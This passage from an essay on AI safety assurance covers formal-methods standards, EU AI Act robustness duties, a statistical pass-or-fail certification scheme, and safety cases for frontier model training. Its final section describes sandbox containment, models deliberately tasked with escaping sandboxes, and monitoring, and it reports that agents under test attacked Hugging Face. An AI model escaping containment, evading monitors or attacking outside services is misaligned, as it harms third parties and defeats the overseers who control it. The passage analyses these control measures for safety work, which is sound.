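Some other standards go further and recommend formal methods. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, reports that ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles recommends them for high-risk systems, as do ISO/IEC 24029 and ISO/IEC 5469. These documents also divide the work of writing a specification among three specialists. A safety engineer states a requirement based on a risk analysis, a control engineer turns it into a concrete limit such as a maximum temperature, and a formal methods expert translates the limit for a verifier. Fink and colleagues add that these steps often need several rounds, partly because the specialists use different technical languages.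 By contrast, IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industry, does not yet cover neural networks in safety systems.

ISO/IEC 42119-3, still a draft in August 2026, describes formal methods, simulation and statistical evaluation. An organisation can choose any one of these or any combination, so a company could follow the document without formally proving anything. Another draft, BSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2026), covers statistical methods.

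The EU's AI Act does not mention formal methods in its main duties on accuracy and robustness. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of both and suggests backup plans as one way to make them robust. Article 9 requires developers to define metrics and probabilistic thresholds before testing such systems against them. Either a proof or a well-designed test could support compliance. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws.

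### A public limit and a pass-or-fail test

Levy and Perl object that neither article specifies an acceptable failure rate or the form of the evidence. Under their two-stage scheme, a public authority first sets a maximum failure probability, δ, and the range of input changes, ε, that the system must withstand. They compare this to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society tolerates in exchange for mobility. The developer then uses RoMA and gRoMA, the sampling methods that extrapolate from a bell curve, to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. The system passes if the bound is at most δ.

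The scheme has the advantage of being much closer to a falsifiable claim than a file showing that a company held the required meetings. The authority has to choose a limit in public before anyone knows the result, and people affected by the system can challenge the limit. An independent body can repeat the test without seeing the weights, and the developer has to repeat it after every significant update.

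In Levy and Perl's example, an emergency braking system, δ is one failure in a billion hours. They divide this limit among glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise, and weight each by how often it occurs. Suppose glare affects 1% of hours, scratches affect 0.1%, and noise is always present. The authority could then allow these failure rates per hour in each condition:

0.01 × (3 × 10^−8) + 0.001 × (3 × 10^−7) + 1 × (4 × 10^−10) = 10^−9

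If scratched lenses are really ten times as common, the total rises to 3.7 × 10^−9, nearly four times the limit, even though the network hasn't changed and every individual test result is still correct. The certificate's reliability depends on how accurate the assumed distribution of conditions is, so someone has to measure that distribution on the road.

The example also mixes units, because the limit is per hour but the method estimates the probability of misreading one altered picture. At 30 pictures a second, a car processes 108,000 pictures an hour, so an error rate of one in a billion pictures means about one misread picture every 9,300 hours. A single misread picture need not cause a collision, so converting one rate into the other requires a model of the whole car, which the scheme does not include.

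A more serious gap is that gRoMA starts only from pictures that the network already classifies correctly. If the network overlooks one pedestrian in 100 in unaltered pictures, gRoMA doesn't count those errors, and the network could still pass.

When the scores do not fit a bell curve, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing ε until they do, or testing every input. For a language model, narrowing ε might mean certifying it against synonym swaps instead of typing errors. This is similar to what the engineer did by removing the failing incomes from the housing benefit's domain. Levy and Perl ask developers to disclose the uncertified inputs, but users would still make typing errors that the certification does not cover.

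The scheme also does not cover deliberate attacks, fairness or inputs outside the agreed range. Cars and aircraft are also an awkward example for the AI Act, because Articles 9 and 15 do not apply to them directly. The EU regulates them under separate safety laws and has to write the Act's requirements into those laws. The scheme would fit more easily into a safety case, where a sampling result could support one sub-claim about perception and other evidence would cover the rest.

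### Safety cases before a model is finished

A safety case usually concerns a finished product, but a very capable model might cause harm while developers are still training it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that for the most advanced models, developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company concedes that it will be hard to make these cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

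The evidence for approval is mainly empirical. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes tests of the model and its safeguards, followed by a safety review before the model moves from research to use by employees and then to public release. During research, the models work in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments without live internet access. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continuously try to escape from these sandboxes. Other programs monitor the models' reasoning and actions, and the company measures how reliably this monitoring detects unsafe behaviour. OpenAI tightened these controls after agents it was testing attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and it no longer relies on sandboxing alone.

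Attempts to escape are a guided search for failures, so they can show that the sandbox is insecure but cannot give a failure rate. A stronger model may escape where the current ones failed.

A sandbox is easier to verify than the model inside it because it is conventional software whose purpose engineers can state precisely. Like a guard, it limits what an untrusted model can do. Engineers could try to prove that no message leaves a particular part of the sandbox, as the developers of the seL4 kernel proved that their kernel keeps programs apart. The proof would depend on assumptions about the hardware and the administrators' settings, so the escape tests would still be useful for finding assumptions that are false.

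No comparable specification exists for whether the model has acceptable aims, so that part of the case has to rest on tests and monitoring. OpenAI describes oversight by its internal Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board. Lee and colleagues instead envisage government bodies or accredited third parties examining a developer's case. Outside reviewers could hold a developer to its case more easily if the case specified which results, such as a single successful escape, would stop the training run.
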